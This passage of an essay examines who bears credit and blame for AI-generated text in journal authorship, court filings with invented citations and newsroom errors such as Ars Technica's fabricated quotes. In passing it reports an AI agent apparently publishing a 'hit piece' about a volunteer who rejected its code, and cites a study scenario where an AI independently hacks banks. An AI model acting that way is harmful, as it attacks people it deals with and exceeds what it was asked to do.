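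4. Those people are authors all the same.
5. So answerability for the whole paper is not a condition of authorship, and COPE cannot exclude AI systems merely because they lack it.

Levy accepts that AI systems fail the ICMJE criteria but complains that journals list many human authors who fail them too.

A defender of the rules could argue that some of the people journals list as authors are not really authors. Levy considers this reply, which would put specialists in a lesser category, a kind of "authorship-lite". But some of the most important papers in science might then have no full authors.

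Alternatively, journals could ask each author to answer only for his or her own part. A statistician can explain the statistics and correct them if they are wrong, but an AI system that ran the same analysis cannot take responsibility even for that. Levy describes this option and calls it the least disruptive, since it keeps nearly everyone who now counts as an author and still excludes AI. It seems to me the best reply, and it means that the paper's title overstates the argument, because Levy has shown only that authors needn't answer for a whole paper. In a shorter version, *AI Authorship*, Levy calls it arbitrary to demand responsibility of machines when humans can't supply it, and leaves out the option of answering only for one's own part.

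The ICMJE criterion may also be less demanding than Levy supposes. It requires authors to make sure that questions about the work are investigated, which a person can do without understanding every part of the paper. Levy objects that a research coordinator who took no part in the research could do this too, but an author has to meet all four ICMJE criteria, and that coordinator would fail the other three.

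Bioethics editors defend the ban on different grounds in the *Editors' Statement on the Responsible Use of Generative AI Technologies*. They write that an AI system may be able to give an account of how an article came about, but it lacks moral responsibility. One reader of Levy's blog post was more worried that human co-authors would have less reason to check what a machine produced if they did not have to take responsibility for it.

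Excluding AI from the byline leaves open whether the human should be on it. *Authorship without writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) compares some researchers who use AI to senior authors, and argues that even a complete AI draft can be legitimate under the criteria many fields accept. The ICMJE wording partly supports this, because either drafting a paper or reviewing its content counts. A researcher who designed the study, reviewed the AI draft properly, approved it and agreed to be accountable seems to qualify without having written a sentence.

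### A guarantor instead of an author

Udo Schuklenk, who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for a quarter of a century, argued in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (July 2026) that journals should stop asking who wrote a paper. He holds that a journal's job is to certify that a manuscript makes a competent and original contribution. Editors can judge that from the text, but they can't establish where the sentences came from, because AI detectors are unreliable and nobody can verify what authors report about themselves. Many journals already hide authors' names from reviewers on the ground that they have no bearing on merit.

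Schuklenk would instead require a guarantor, an identifiable person who vouches that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who accepts professional consequences if they are not. The guarantor would become accountable by submitting the paper, and universities and funders could work out who deserved the credit.

This plan resembles the Swedish press law, with a volunteer in place of an appointed editor, and it has a similar weakness. Schuklenk mentions people who send the journal two or three article-length manuscripts a week. They could sign a warranty for each one, but it is hard to believe they could check them all, and the warranty is worth little unless journals punish false ones. The plan also works less well for medical reviews than for philosophy, because readers with a guarantee that the facts are right still don't know who chose the evidence.

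### Losing the credit and keeping the blame

Schuklenk's guarantor takes the blame for a bad paper without necessarily earning credit for a good one. Porsdam Mann and colleagues had argued in 2023 that people who use AI should expect the same. Carelessness is enough to make someone blameworthy for a bad result, however little work they did, but credit for a good result requires effort, talent or sacrifice. Using AI reduces the work and therefore the credit, but it doesn't excuse carelessness. An editor who spends two minutes approving an excellent AI-written story has achieved very little, but if the story is libellous, the editor can be blamed for spending only two minutes on it.

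In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested whether the public agrees. In 2023 they asked 1,802 people in four countries about Robin, who published a blog post after quickly skimming it. Robin had written the post without AI, generated it with an ordinary language model, or generated it with a model trained on Robin's own earlier writing. Participants rated Robin's credit from 0 to 100 if told the post was useful and did a lot of good, or Robin's blame if told it was full of disinformation and did harm. The table gives the change in points from the version without AI, with asterisks marking statistically significant differences.

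| Country | Credit, ordinary model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, ordinary model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

In Britain, America and China, participants gave Robin less credit for using an ordinary model than for using no AI, but did not blame Robin significantly less. A programming error spoiled the no-AI version in Singapore, the fourth country. British participants blamed Robin more for using AI at all. In Britain and America, Robin regained most of the credit when using the personalised model, perhaps because people thought Robin had earned it through earlier work. In China, Robin's credit did not differ significantly between the two models. Robin only skimmed the post in every version, so the experiment doesn't show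 how much credit people would give an editor who had spent an afternoon checking a draft.

Owners can get more of the blame than their robots for harm, but less of the praise for good. *The Double Standard of Ownership* (Washington and Friedman, 2025) reports three experiments with 746 Americans about pets and robots that did good or harm. In one, a robot knocked down a man who had entered its owner's garden. When the man was an elderly neighbour with dementia, participants blamed the owner more than the robot, by about one point on a seven-point scale. When he was a criminal, they praised the robot more than the owner, by 0.7 points. A human security guard, by contrast, got more of both the blame and the praise than the boss did. Calling an AI system a colleague may therefore not help its editor if readers still think of it as equipment.

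People also hold a human more responsible for a shared mistake when the other team member is an AI system. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 participants read about a two-member team that mishandled bank loans, for example by discriminating against applicants. The stories didn't show which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the human's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher when the partner was an AI system than when it was another person, even when they imagined being that human themselves. This seems to be because they saw the AI system as less autonomous. The researchers did not preregister the studies, but the effect appeared in all four.

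In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, however, 300 participants read about a legal decision and held the human reviewer less responsible when the AI system had a larger role. This is compatible with Nyilasy and colleagues' finding, since an editor might get more blame for working with a machine than with a person, but less as the machine does more of the job. The scenarios also differed in how much authority they gave the reviewer, so the AI's role may not fully explain the difference. In one part of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), either a human or an AI told the other to make money, and the other decided independently to hack banks. Participants put more blame on whichever did the hacking. People might likewise put some blame on an AI system that invents a lawsuit nobody asked for.

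The loss of credit shows up at work too. In the experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers took the part of a human resources manager and ranked other workers' profiles. Accuracy mattered most, but a worker who was ten percentage points less accurate could still rank higher by relying less on AI. That goes further than Porsdam Mann and colleagues' argument, which gives no reason to prefer worse work. It also gives people a motive to hide their use of AI, although hiding it carries its own risk. Brake, Lee and Friedman (2026), in *Not All Authors Are Equal*, found that people judged a poet who entered ChatGPT's poem in a contest about as harshly as one who entered a friend's. (The effect of disclosure on readers' trust is a separate question.)

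### Liable for the whole text, owner of a part

The law also divides credit and blame differently, because copyright exists to encourage people to create and defamation law exists to protect people whom a publication injures. The shares can differ even when all the authors are human. Kogan's contribution entitled her to 20% of the writer's income from the film. If the screenplay had libelled someone and a court had held her and Martin jointly liable, the claimant could have collected the full damages from either of them, leaving the two to settle their shares afterwards.

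The gap can be wider with an AI draft. Suppose the editor rewrote 100 of the contractor story's 600 words but left the AI system's sentence about the fraud suit unchanged. The newspaper and the editor can both be liable for that sentence. In America, copyright covers the words the editor rewrote, if they are original enough, and any creative human arrangement of the rest.

If a rival website copies the AI-written paragraphs, it also becomes liable to the contractor for repeating the accusation, but it may not have infringed the newspaper's copyright. The newspaper may badly want the copy taken down, because the original publisher of a libel can also be liable for repetition it should have foreseen. It can ask the website to remove the false sentence, but it can't use copyright to demand this.

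## The duty of the lawyer who signs a court filing

The lawyer who signs a court filing is answerable to the court for all of it, even if a team drafted it, some paragraphs came from old briefs or another firm supplied the research. This is simpler than copyright, where a dispute can end with several people each owning a share of a text.

### What a signature certifies

In American federal courts, this duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. As Richmond (2025) explains in *Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, at least one lawyer must sign every pleading and written motion, and a party without a lawyer signs personally. After "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", the signer certifies that the legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that the factual claims have supporting evidence or are likely to.

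A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for having checked it but does not guarantee that everything in it is true. Rule 11 requires a proper inquiry, so a lawyer who made one and still got the law wrong has complied, while sincere belief in an unchecked brief is not enough. The committee that drafted the 1983 version of the rule listed factors that affect whether an inquiry is reasonable, including how much time the signer had and whether the signer relied on another lawyer. Relying on another lawyer is easier to excuse for a fact that only a distant colleague knew than for a citation, which the signer can look up in a minute.

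The duty also applies to clients who sign filings. Business Guides, a publisher of trade directories, planted errors in its listings to catch copyists, and asked a court to stop a rival whose directory supposedly contained ten of them. A court clerk telephoned the companies concerned and found that nine of the ten listings were accurate. Business Guides had lawyers, but in 1991 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a sanction against the company because its president had signed the application without a reasonable inquiry.

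Since 1993, a law firm has had to share responsibility for its lawyers' violations in all but exceptional cases. Courts may impose no sanction greater than is needed to deter a repeat violation.

### Briefs for people without a lawyer

Someone who can't afford full representation may pay a lawyer to write a brief, then sign and file it alone. The American Bar Association (ABA) accepted this practice in Formal Opinion 07-446, *Undisclosed Legal Assistance to Pro Se Litigants* (2007), and did not require anyone to tell the court. Critics had complained that a hidden lawyer gives these litigants an unfair advantage, because judges read papers by unrepresented people leniently. The ABA replied that a judge would recognise a lawyer's work from its quality and see no need for leniency.

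A litigant who files a brief ghostwritten by a lawyer answers to the court for it. The ABA reads rules like Rule 11 as applying only to a lawyer who signs, because only that lawyer has made a statement to the court. The ghostwriter still owes the client competent work. Some states had stricter rules. Colorado, for example, required the lawyer's name and contact details on the document.

People who use a chatbot instead of a lawyer also sign their filings alone, but they have no professional to complain about. The ABA's point about quality is weaker now, because a fluent brief no longer suggests that a lawyer wrote it.

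### Four early cases

The best-known AI case, *Mata v. Avianca*, began with a passenger who said a serving cart had injured his knee. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, did the research with ChatGPT and wrote the brief. Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed it. The brief cited seven cases that didn't exist, as Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod recounts in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026). Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find the cases. When Judge P. Kevin Castel demanded copies, Schwartz got the text of the "opinions" from ChatGPT, and LoDuca filed them with a sworn statement.

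In June 2023 Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on LoDuca, Schwartz and their firm jointly. LoDuca had trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, but had read none of the cases himself. Schwartz was also liable, even though LoDuca had signed the filing, because Rule 11 applies to anyone responsible for a violation. Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith, based partly on what Vaquill, a legal data company, quotes as "false and misleading statements to the Court".

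In *Lacey v. State Farm* (California, 2025), a lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to prepare an outline for a brief and sent it to K&L Gates, whose lawyers didn't know where the research had come from. They used it in the brief, and nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. When Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the dispute for the court, asked about those two, the firms sent a corrected brief that contained more AI errors. He ordered the firms to pay a combined $31,100 towards the other side's costs but did not sanction any individual lawyer.

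In *Johnson v. Dunn* (Alabama, 2025), Matthew Reeves, a partner at Butler Snow, added invented citations from ChatGPT to two motions that William Cranford had worked on and filed. Both motions also carried the name of William Lunsford, who led their practice group. The opposing lawyers discovered the fake citations. Rule 11 doesn't cover discovery motions, so Judge Anna Manasco used the court's inherent power over the lawyers who appear before it. She publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She cleared the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI and had responded well after the fake citations were discovered.

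Wilner's approach suits a failure that nobody in particular caused, and a firm can change its procedures. But a large firm can easily afford $31,100, whereas the three men had to show Manasco's order to their clients and to the judges in their other cases.

Lawyers in England have a duty not to mislead the court, though England has no Rule 11. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), a junior barrister, Sarah Forey, drafted and signed a homeless man's claim against a London council, citing five cases that did not exist. The Haringey Law Centre, where the solicitor Victor Amadigwu was responsible for the case, had instructed her. When the council's lawyers asked for copies of the cases, the law centre dismissed the problem as minor citation errors. A judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each.

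Forey denied using AI to write the claim. A more senior court concluded that she had either used it or deliberately included false citations, and that her conduct met the threshold for contempt. It didn't start contempt proceedings, partly because of her inexperience and the unanswered questions about her supervision. It referred Forey and Amadigwu to their professional regulators, and told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures.

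### The 2026 decisions

*Fletcher*, the first of the leading American decisions of 2026, arose from an appeal against sanctions on a lawyer for suing without investigating his client's claims. His colleague Heather Hersh signed the reply brief alone. It contained 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. Hersh blamed "publicly available versions of the cases", so the court searched the databases she named and didn't find the errors in any that were not AI products. It concluded that AI had drafted most or all of the brief and that she had checked nothing, and it fined her $2,500. Elrod added that the court had once considered requiring lawyers to certify that a human had checked any AI text, but had decided that the existing rules were enough.

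The law firm in the Ninth Circuit case *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) divided its work much as a newsroom does when editors review AI drafts. Law graduates without licences wrote the legal arguments in its immigration briefs. Mike Sethi, apparently the managing attorney, reviewed and signed the briefs but did not normally check the citations. His colleague William Rounds argued the case in court. One brief cited two invented cases, including "Eduardo v. Garland". Sethi called the citations typographical errors and offered real cases with similar names, but these did not support his points. Rounds told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded that someone might have.

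The firm had banned AI and told its writers to check their own citations, but the Ninth Circuit held that Sethi had broken the rules by signing and filing the brief. Although the clients won their case, the court fined both lawyers $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The judges wrote that they might have been more lenient if the two had promptly admitted the use of AI and apologised.

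A second lawyer's signature on a filing doesn't guarantee that the second lawyer checked it. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi contract dispute, both sides filed invented citations. Out-of-state lawyers drafted the documents, and the local lawyer on each side was, in the court's word, "rubberstamping" them, according to Reason's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides*. All four lawyers had signed, FindLaw notes. The judge removed all four from the case, fined them $8,000 in total, and barred two of them from her district for two years, according to Mealey's *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (2026).

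Supervising lawyers also have duties. In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), after sanctioning another lawyer in the case, the court wrote that a supervising lawyer should at least read and understand every pleading and check its citations.

Courts can also apply the rule without determining whether AI was involved. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), Judge John Bush and his colleagues found more than two dozen false citations and misstatements in a set of appeals about a fireworks show. They asked the two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, whether they had used AI and who had written the briefs. The lawyers refused to answer and accused the court of harassing them. They had to pay $15,000 each, plus the city's legal fees and double its costs. Bush never decided whether AI had made the errors, because lawyers must read and verify every citation, whatever its source. The Nebraska Supreme Court took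 the same view in December, in a case where the lawyer denied using AI for the disputed passage. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) found that a commercial tracker had counted the case as an AI incident anyway.

Signing works less well for testimony, because a witness statement is supposed to come from the witness. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) relays a Guardian report about an English police officer who gave Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother. He asked for "the most tear-jerking" personal statement possible, to get the highest sentence. The appeal judges held that no officer should prepare a witness statement this way. If the mother had read the statement and agreed with all of it, she would have adopted it, but Copilot would still have written the description of her grief.

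### What the count shows

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly figures fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

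Some of the fall is probably due to delay in finding cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 at the end of December 2025. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, 1,390 of its present cases date from 2026 and 944 from earlier years, so the count for those earlier years has grown by about a third since the end of 2025. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 grows by a similar proportion, it could overtake the second quarter's. The drop in the fourth quarter is larger, but those figures are the newest and least complete.

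Charlotin's database includes only decisions in which a court found or implied reliance on invented material, plus a few in which someone alleged it. It omits fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but never wrote about. Many entries record only a warning. By Vaquill's count in October, people without lawyers accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American entries. Entries involving American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026 by the time of the count.

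Other counts use different definitions. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in October by including suspected ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools.

### Have sanctions worked?

Several judges think sanctions have been too weak. In *Johnson*, Manasco wrote that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite". Bush called smaller fines "plainly" inadequate, given the continuous stream of cases.

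The number of invented citations that courts catch can't show whether AI-assisted briefs are becoming more reliable, because lawyers' use of AI and courts' ability to detect its mistakes have both changed. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, 20 of which cite an invented case, and courts catch 10 of those. The next year lawyers file 5,000, 50 of which cite an invented case, and courts with better software catch 40. The number caught has quadrupled, although the share of briefs that cite an invented case has halved from 2% to 1%.

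The useful figure would be the share of AI-assisted filings that contain invented authorities, measured the same way each quarter. Researchers could take a random sample of filings and check every citation against court records, using free tools like those *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes. They would also need to know which filings in the sample involved AI, and lawyers with something to hide might not tell them.

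Even if the share of filings with invented cases falls, sanctions might not be the reason. A bad filing requires an AI system to invent a case and a signer to miss it, and a fine can only change the signer's behaviour. If 10% of AI drafts contain an invented case and 2% of filings do, signers are missing one bad draft in five. If better models then cut the share of bad drafts to 2% and the share of bad filings falls to 1%, signers are missing one in two, so filings have improved even though signers have become more careless. To isolate the effect of sanctions, researchers could compare how the share of bad filings changed after a severe order like Manasco's with how it changed in similar courts that had no such order.

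Some lawyers have not learned from earlier trouble. A judge in another case had found Hersh reckless in 2025 but had not fined her, trusting that she had learned her lesson. Irion and Egli both had records of misleading courts. But a database of fake citations does not record the lawyers who read about *Mata* and started checking their citations.

Fines are often small. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 across the 158 entries for American lawyers that list a dollar figure, counting payments towards the other side's fees. Lawyers have more to fear from professional discipline. The Daily Journal's *State Bar charges 3 attorneys over AI-generated fake citations* reports that California's state bar and one lawyer agreed on a 30-day suspension, subject to approval, over a motion with invented citations.

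The courts in *Fletcher* and *LNU* both tied the severity of the penalty to the lawyers' evasions. That gives lawyers a good reason to confess quickly but a weaker one to check a brief before filing it. Sanctions have not stopped careless filing, and nobody has the data to say how much they have prevented.

### When a judge signs

In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained similar errors. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a suit against the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyer pointed out that the opinion contained false quotations and misdescribed several cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had blocked a state law against diversity programmes. His order named people who weren't parties to the case and quoted words that weren't in the law. Wingate replaced the order and at first blamed clerical errors.

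Senator Charles Grassley asked both judges for an explanation, and they replied in October. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT against his chambers' policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used another AI tool, Perplexity, to help with the draft. Both acknowledged the mistake, said the drafts had gone out before the usual review, and described tighter procedures.

Sethi gave a similar explanation in *LNU*, where an unlicensed writer had apparently broken the firm's ban on AI and no lawyer had checked the work. He was fined and suspended. Rule 11 binds lawyers and parties but not judges, so nobody could seek a sanction against Judges Neals or Wingate. They explained what had happened three months after the withdrawals, and only after a senator asked.

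A higher court can still undo the ruling. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the trial judge in *Payne v. State*, a Georgia murder case from May 2026, as relying on AI material. The state's supreme court vacated the judge's order and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent authorities.

### What the rule depends on

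The signature duty still applies when AI drafts a court filing because it falls entirely on the signer. The signer has to explain the brief even if the drafter can't, and the court can fine or suspend the signer. The signer also has to look up each citation, however convincing it seems, so fluent writing doesn't excuse a mistake. If AI produces briefs faster than a lawyer can check them, the lawyer has to file only as many as they can check.

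The duty is easier to enforce in court than almost anywhere else. A citation gives a volume and page, so anyone can quickly check whether the case exists. Opposing lawyers also have a strong reason to check, as the airline's lawyers did in *Mata*, the council's in *Ayinde* and the prisoner's in *Johnson*. In *LNU*, though, the government's lawyers filed their answering brief without flagging the invented cases.

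Opponents may also miss subtler errors. Elrod observes that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. The Ninth Circuit thinks such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, because finding them can require reading the source closely.

Most published writing has no page references and no opposing party to check it. The invented fraud suit in the contractor story would be as easy to look up as a fake precedent, but few readers would have a reason to search a court index. The contractor has a reason, but normally sees the story only after publication.

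## How newsrooms assign blame for AI errors

The contractor will probably call the newsroom before hiring a lawyer. Newsrooms have their own customs for deciding who explains a mistake, who corrects it and who is disciplined for it.

### Bylines, corrections and retractions

At a typical newspaper, the reporter gathers the facts and answers to a desk editor for each of them. The desk editor assigns the story, questions anything doubtful and decides when it is ready to run. The editor-in-chief sets the standards and answers to the public for the whole publication, and the publisher decides how many staff it has. When someone reports an error, the desk editor would ask the reporter where the information came from, and who gets the blame depends largely on the answer.

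Readers see little of how newsrooms assign blame. They see the reporter's byline, but most papers don't name the desk editor. Corrections fix factual errors and usually name nobody, although the New York Times often adds that a mistake arose "because of an editing error", which clears the reporter. Editors' notes cover more serious failings, such as plagiarism, and a retraction withdraws the whole article. The publication issues all three in its own name, even when one person was at fault.

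The code of ethics of the Society of Professional Journalists, an American body, asks journalists to take responsibility for the accuracy of their work and to verify information before releasing it. The Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which Reporters Without Borders and partner organisations published in 2023, addresses media outlets. Under the charter, outlets are accountable for everything they publish and should decide in advance who is responsible for their AI systems. The two documents are compatible because both can be responsible for a story's accuracy, the reporter to the paper and the paper to its readers. But neither document explains how to divide the fault between a reporter who made an error and a manager who set up the work so that nobody checked it.

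Employers' rules on AI vary. The Associated Press told its staff in 2023 to treat the output of generative AI as unvetted source material. The New York Times prohibits generative AI in its newsroom without human guidance and review, according to CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026). Nexstar, which owns television stations, requires "all writing and reporting" to be the work of the people involved in the story, as Poynter (2026) reports. An AI draft of the contractor story would break Nexstar's rule even if someone checked it carefully, while at the Times it would depend on whether someone had reviewed the draft properly.

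Some rules let newsrooms publish AI output that no one has reviewed. Poynter's *Public AI ethics guidelines* (2025) includes a template for newsrooms to adapt, which covers chatbot answers that reach readers before any staff member has read them. It calls for safeguards, verified training material and regular monitoring by the editorial team. If such a chatbot invented a lawsuit, the people who designed and monitor it would have to take responsibility for the error, because no reporter or desk editor would have seen the text before it went out.

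### The invented quotations at Ars Technica

On Friday 13 February 2026, Ars Technica ran a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain popular charting software. Shambaugh had rejected code from what appeared to be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, and the agent had apparently published a "hit piece" about him. Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, and Kyle Orland, its senior gaming editor, shared the byline. The story attributed several sentences to Shambaugh's blog that did not appear there. In one, he supposedly warned that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace".

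Shambaugh pointed out that he had never written or said these things, and the site pulled the story the same day, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. On Sunday the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, published a retraction. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) called the quotations "a serious failure of our standards" and said that a review of recent work had found no other problems. Fisher also apologised to Shambaugh and readers.

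Edwards then gave his own account on Bluesky. Management had told him not to comment until it had done so. He said he had been working from bed with a fever and very little sleep when he mistook ChatGPT's paraphrases of the blog for quotations, and that he failed to check them against the original. Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* reports that he took "full responsibility" and said Orland had "no role in this error". Orland said he had always followed the site's AI rule "to the best of my knowledge at the time a story is published".

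Many readers were dissatisfied. On 27 February the creative director, Aurich Lawson, closed their comment thread, writing that the review was complete and that "the appropriate internal steps have been taken". By the next day, Edwards's author page described him in the past tense. Lawson promised readers a guide to how the site uses AI, but said the site did not comment on personnel decisions (TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026)).

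The site's editors received little blame. MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* rightly credited Fisher and his team with reacting quickly. But neither Fisher in his note nor Lawson in a comment said whether an editor had checked the quotations against the blog, which was public and cited in the story as its source.

Edwards had the most control over this error. He chose the tools and could have opened the blog in a minute. Orland's position is less clear. Reporters who share a story normally trust each other's notes, so it is fair to hold each of them to their own part, as some would do with a scientific paper's co-authors. But a joint byline doesn't show readers who did which part, and the only public evidence clearing Orland is his word and Edwards's.

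Only management could have required someone else to check Edwards's quotations. Fisher stressed that the site does not permit AI-generated material unless it is labelled, and that this rule is "not optional". But people can only follow such a rule if they know they are using AI text, and Edwards broke it without knowing, because he thought he was pasting in Shambaugh's words. An editor required to open the source of every quotation would have found the problem. Management may have since introduced that requirement, but the change it announced was a guide for readers.

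### The reading list and the Poilievre quotation

More people handled the fake books in the Chicago Sun-Times, and they had much more time to notice them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), which also printed the supplement, reported that Marco Buscaglia put it together for King Features in February 2025, three months before it appeared. Another article in the supplement quoted a food anthropologist at Cornell University who does not seem to exist. *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage* (2025) notes that the material should have had to get past the writer, editors at King Features and staff at both newspapers.

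King Features said it had a strict policy against using AI to create content and that Buscaglia had not disclosed using it. Fortune reported that it was unclear who at King Features was supposed to have edited his work. Nobody at the Sun-Times was supposed to edit it, and Victor Lim, a vice president at the paper's owner, told 404 Media (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*) that the company had never reviewed inserts from King Features because "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process for this".

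Buscaglia, the freelancer, took reporters' calls and blamed himself, though he also mentioned a "lack of oversight". King Features issued a statement. Melissa Bell, the chief executive of the Sun-Times's owner, at first took the section for "an AI-generated joke", according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. She then apologised to readers for what she called human error. The columnist Telander complained in *What the Sun-Times' AI blunder says about the future of journalism* that "everybody blamed everybody on down the food chain". That seems a little unfair to Bell, whose company also promised to review such inserts in future. But Buscaglia is the only person known to have lost work, and he had the least say over whether anyone would read the section before it was printed.

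The New York Times's mistake came from someone much more senior, its Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff. On 14 April 2026 she reported that Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, had in a March speech called politicians who left his party "turncoats". A reader named Iris looked up the March speeches, couldn't find the remark, and asked Stevis-Gridneff about it on Bluesky the next day. The Times corrected the article on 1 May, replacing the quotation with a milder one from an April speech (The Walrus' *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (2026)). The original had also run in print, on page A7 (Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*).

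The editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, said that an AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation. It blamed the reporter for not verifying the tool's output. That is fair, and as a bureau chief she had more control over her work than a freelancer does. But the note did not mention any editor or explain why it took 16 days to act on a question that a reader had answered from public speeches.

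Less than two weeks after the correction, the Times emailed its freelancers, reminding them not to submit anything generative AI had produced or modified. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) found the timing strange, since a bureau chief had written the Poilievre story, but a spokesperson said the email had nothing to do with recent events. After the episode with Alex Preston's book review, the paper's union had complained that journalists were told to use AI "ethically" but got "little guidance on what exactly that means". Korte, a Wisconsin State Journal reporter, had a similar complaint. According to the UW–Madison School of Journalism and Mass Communication, the newspaper had put an AI program on Korte's work computer without training or a written policy. When managers leave the rules vague, they can decide after an error that the reporter broke them.

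In all three cases, people outside the newsroom found the error: the misquoted man, readers who looked for the books, and Iris. Editors may well catch other AI errors that nobody hears about, but the contractor would be unwise to count on the newspaper noticing the invented lawsuit first.

### Fifty-two articles under one name

A byline normally gives readers someone to ask about an article, but at Quartz the reporter is hard to reach. Waugh found that the writer with at least 52 AI-assisted articles in one day had no biography or photograph on the site and no email address for readers to use.

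The Quartz articles were mostly rewrites of material from other sources, on subjects ranging from the best dogs for children to drug research and cybersecurity. A writer who had covered the energy industry for ten years might notice a wrong figure in a fluent paragraph, but nobody knows every subject Quartz covers that well. Comparing each rewrite with its source would catch what the AI system had added or distorted, but not mistakes in the source itself.

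Waugh's count doesn't show whether anyone else reviews the articles. They average about 400 words, and a checker who spent 15 minutes on each would need 13 hours to review one day's 52 articles. Quartz's owner, a software company that bought the site in 2025, could pay for that, but Waugh's impression is that it would rather put its effort into newsletters and fill the website cheaply. If one of the articles libelled somebody, it would be odd to blame the writer for missing it without first asking who decided that one person should produce 52 a day.

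### What press councils have decided

Press councils, which hear complaints about journalism under voluntary codes, generally treat AI errors the same as human ones. In 2024 Germany's council added a sentence to its code making newsrooms responsible for all their editorial content, however they produced it. Its spokesman, Manfred Protze, said that when the council judges a complaint, it doesn't matter who made the article or with what tools (Deutscher Presserat, *Redaktionen auch für KI-generierte Inhalte ethisch verantwortlich*, 2024). South Africa's council had taken a similar view that January and added that "human eyes and hands" must check AI material (Ndlovu, 2024). In a blog post for the British regulator IPSO, Steigenberger writes that responsibility "always rests with the publisher" (*Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*).

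The German council applied its rule in March 2026. Business Insider's German site had published a first-person account by a named but AI-invented woman who found working from home with a small child fulfilling but lonely. The council reprimanded the site for untruthfulness and for serious breaches of the duties to take care and to correct errors. The site had deleted the article by then, so deletion evidently did not count as a correction (Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Sylt-Video, KI-Bericht und Schleichwerbung* (2026)).

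Two other reprimands from the same round did not involve AI but bear on the American cases. The magazine TV Digital had printed a sister brand's health pages, which promoted particular products, and the council rejected its editors' argument that they were not responsible for those pages. It probably would not have accepted the Sun-Times's assumption about King Features as a defense either. The Berliner Zeitung's website had relied entirely on another outlet for a false story about Afghans who supposedly missed a flight because they were shopping. That ruling would count against a site like Quartz, which mostly rewrites other people's articles.

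A British case shows that whether AI was used matters little in assigning blame. In May 2025 the Telegraph's website described a banking couple on £345,000 a year who could no longer afford five holidays because of private school fees. The couple could not be traced, the family photographs were old stock images, and readers suspected AI. Press Gazette established that a real journalist had interviewed a man by phone, through a public relations firm, and that he had apparently given a false name. The Telegraph cited confidentiality and declined to tell the press regulator, IPSO, how it came to publish the article. IPSO's *02104-25 Fraser v Telegraph.co.uk* (2026) upheld the complaint anyway and made the site publish the ruling.

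IPSO's code requires publishers to take care over accuracy, and a publisher that won't describe its checks can hardly show that it did. The same would be true of a newspaper that couldn't find out who had reviewed an AI draft. A press council can hold the newspaper responsible for the contractor story and make it print the finding, but the newspaper decides whether the reporter, the desk editor or nobody should face consequences.

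### Unions and the use of reporters' names

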